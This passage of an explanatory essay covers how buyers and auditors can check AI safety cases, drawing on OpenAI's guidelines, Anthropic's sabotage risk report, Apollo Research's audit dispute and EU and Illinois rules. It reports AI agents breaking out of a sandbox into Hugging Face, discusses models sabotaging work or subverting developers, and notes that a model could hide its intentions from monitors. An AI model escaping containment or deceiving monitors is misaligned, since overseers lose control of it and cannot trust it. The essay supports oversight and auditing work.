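The finance director still has to decide whether to use the system. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker in her position show that she can explain the assurance case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. She would also record what she doesn't understand and whether that matters. Barrett and colleagues designed tests for these abilities but did not try them on anyone. Even an informal test would be useful. For example, the auditor could ask the director which payments would stop being safe once the bank launches a phone app. Her answer would be better evidence that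 she understands the case than her signature on the report.

### Which steps outsiders can do

How much of this somebody can do depends on what the supplier lets them see:

| Step | What it takes | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare promises with the case | The sales material and the case | Anyone, if the supplier publishes the case |
| Rerun proofs and builds | Source code, proofs and exact tool versions | Anyone, for open projects such as seL4. Otherwise, an auditor bound to secrecy |
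| Check what is running | The live system, or a signed report from it | The customer, on its own computers. For a hosted model, the supplier or its auditor |
| Test assumptions | Test accounts, records, and permission to plant faults | The customer, for its own duties. For the rest, an auditor the supplier has admitted |
| Find missing parts | Network maps, administrator accounts, contracts and interviews | Mostly an auditor working inside the company |

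An outsider can therefore find exaggerated promises, but usually can't tell when the list omits an administrator. Before signing a contract, customers can ask for the right to send an auditor, receive the list and be told about changes to it. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get these rights, but could join other customers in paying for one audit.

### What OpenAI's documents rely on

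Leading AI developers have begun to describe what their safety arguments depend on, but they rarely collect it in one list. OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

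*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the process more fully. The case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone on another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. If anyone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must immediately begin its plan for pausing all affected training.

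The dissent report is a search for defeaters, and the pausing plan serves the same purpose as the last field in an assumption entry. To pause every affected run after someone finds a hole in a sandbox, OpenAI would need to know which runs use that sandbox and which cases rely on it. The plan seems hard to carry out quickly without something like a list of assumptions, though in this account OpenAI does not specifically call for one.

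According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model, inside or outside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models in public use and some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. A buyer who hears that "OpenAI has safety cases" should ask whether one covers the product on sale.

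Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained more directly what the company relies on at each stage. During training, OpenAI says it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, because developers can't yet be sure of the model's alignment. Alignment and controls on the wider system matter more as the model gains access to the outside world. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it should not rely on sandboxes alone, so it now also monitors all internal use in which frontier models have tools. It acknowledges that monitoring works only if the model's reasoning and actions reveal its mistakes.

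The list should have a separate entry for that last dependency. A model skilled enough to escape a sandbox might also be skilled enough to hide its intentions from a monitor, so both layers could fail together. That possibility weakens OpenAI's argument that if one layer of protection fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. An auditor should ask for evidence about both failures in the same model, as well as separate results for each layer.

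### Anthropic's risk report and outside reviews

In 2024, before it had to make a safety case for a real model, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical one. The scenario assumed that Anthropic could not rule out the model's ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic noted that this assumption did not directly affect the safety cases and was included to show readers how risky the model appeared. More safety cases should label background assumptions this way, because a reader who can't tell them from necessary premises may spend time checking the wrong ones.

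Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, published in October 2025, judged the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage work in a way that contributed to a catastrophe to be very low, but not negligible. The argument relied partly on moderate confidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Anthropic did not consider these premises sufficient, so it also analysed particular routes to harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall level of risk, but had reservations about some of the arguments.

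Such a review is useful, but it doesn't amount to the five-step audit, because reviewers can agree with a conclusion while relying on the developer for many of the facts behind it. OpenAI has described a similar arrangement, in which outside assessors examined its methods and evidence because it was impractical for them to run the tests themselves. They found gaps that mattered to the decision, and OpenAI addressed them. This kind of review is good for finding weak reasoning, but it would probably miss a result that somebody copied from the wrong model.

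Assessors working inside the company might be able to do more. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to admit four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to send six people for four months to examine four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subversion, meaning covert work against its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
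- If a model reasoned its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that are unusually clear about the limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo also plans to report questions it couldn't assess. Readers will then know which conclusions rest on OpenAI's word.

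By early December, the two organisations were arguing in public. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was not giving the promised access and had narrowed the whole evaluation to part of one model's training. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. If Meinke is right, though, Apollo would have little basis for judging the claim about internal use, because evidence from training does not show what models did afterwards.

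In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors access similar to an employee's. thezvi welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of that promise. Anyone who cites Apollo's eventual report should state what access Apollo had, just as they would state the number of trials behind a test result.

### Article 13, technical files and SB 315

Article 13 of the EU AI Act governs what the provider of a high-risk AI system must tell the organisation that uses it. It has the same start dates as Article 14, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the kind of system. The provider's instructions must include, among other things:

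- the system's purpose, and the accuracy, robustness and security that users can expect
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce these or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- what people must do to oversee the system
- the computing resources and maintenance it needs, including updates
- how to collect and interpret its logs, where relevant

Another article obliges the organisation to follow the instructions. Together, these rules resemble the Common Criteria's environment objectives, but they are legally binding. For example, a hypothetical recruitment system might be accurate only for applications in English. The provider would have to state that, and an employer that used the system on French applications would probably not be following the instructions.

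Article 13 does not require a list of assumptions. Many of them would appear in the instructions anyway, because they affect accuracy or describe what users must do. But a provider could comply without mentioning its compiler, its key store's administrator or a shared login company, unless it foresaw a risk from one of them.

The Act requires technical documentation to explain the main design choices, including the reasons for them and the assumptions made. It also requires providers to consider what they assume their data measures. These duties produce some written assumptions but no complete list, and the documentation is mainly for authorities and official assessors. So a buyer who wants to see the assumptions has to ask for them in the contract.

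For developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the closest thing to a requirement to list assumptions is in the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Developers who sign it agree to tell the European Commission's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and under what reasonably foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. To do this well, a developer would have to write down many of its assumptions and the observations that would contradict them. The public may see only a summary of what the developer submits.

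In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. This doesn't by itself oblige developers to list their assumptions, so whether they do will depend largely on what auditors ask for. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework could give a favourable opinion even if the framework depends on a false assumption. If the developer has no list, the auditor can draft one from the safety documents, ask the developer to correct it, and report any assumption that nobody was willing to take responsibility for.
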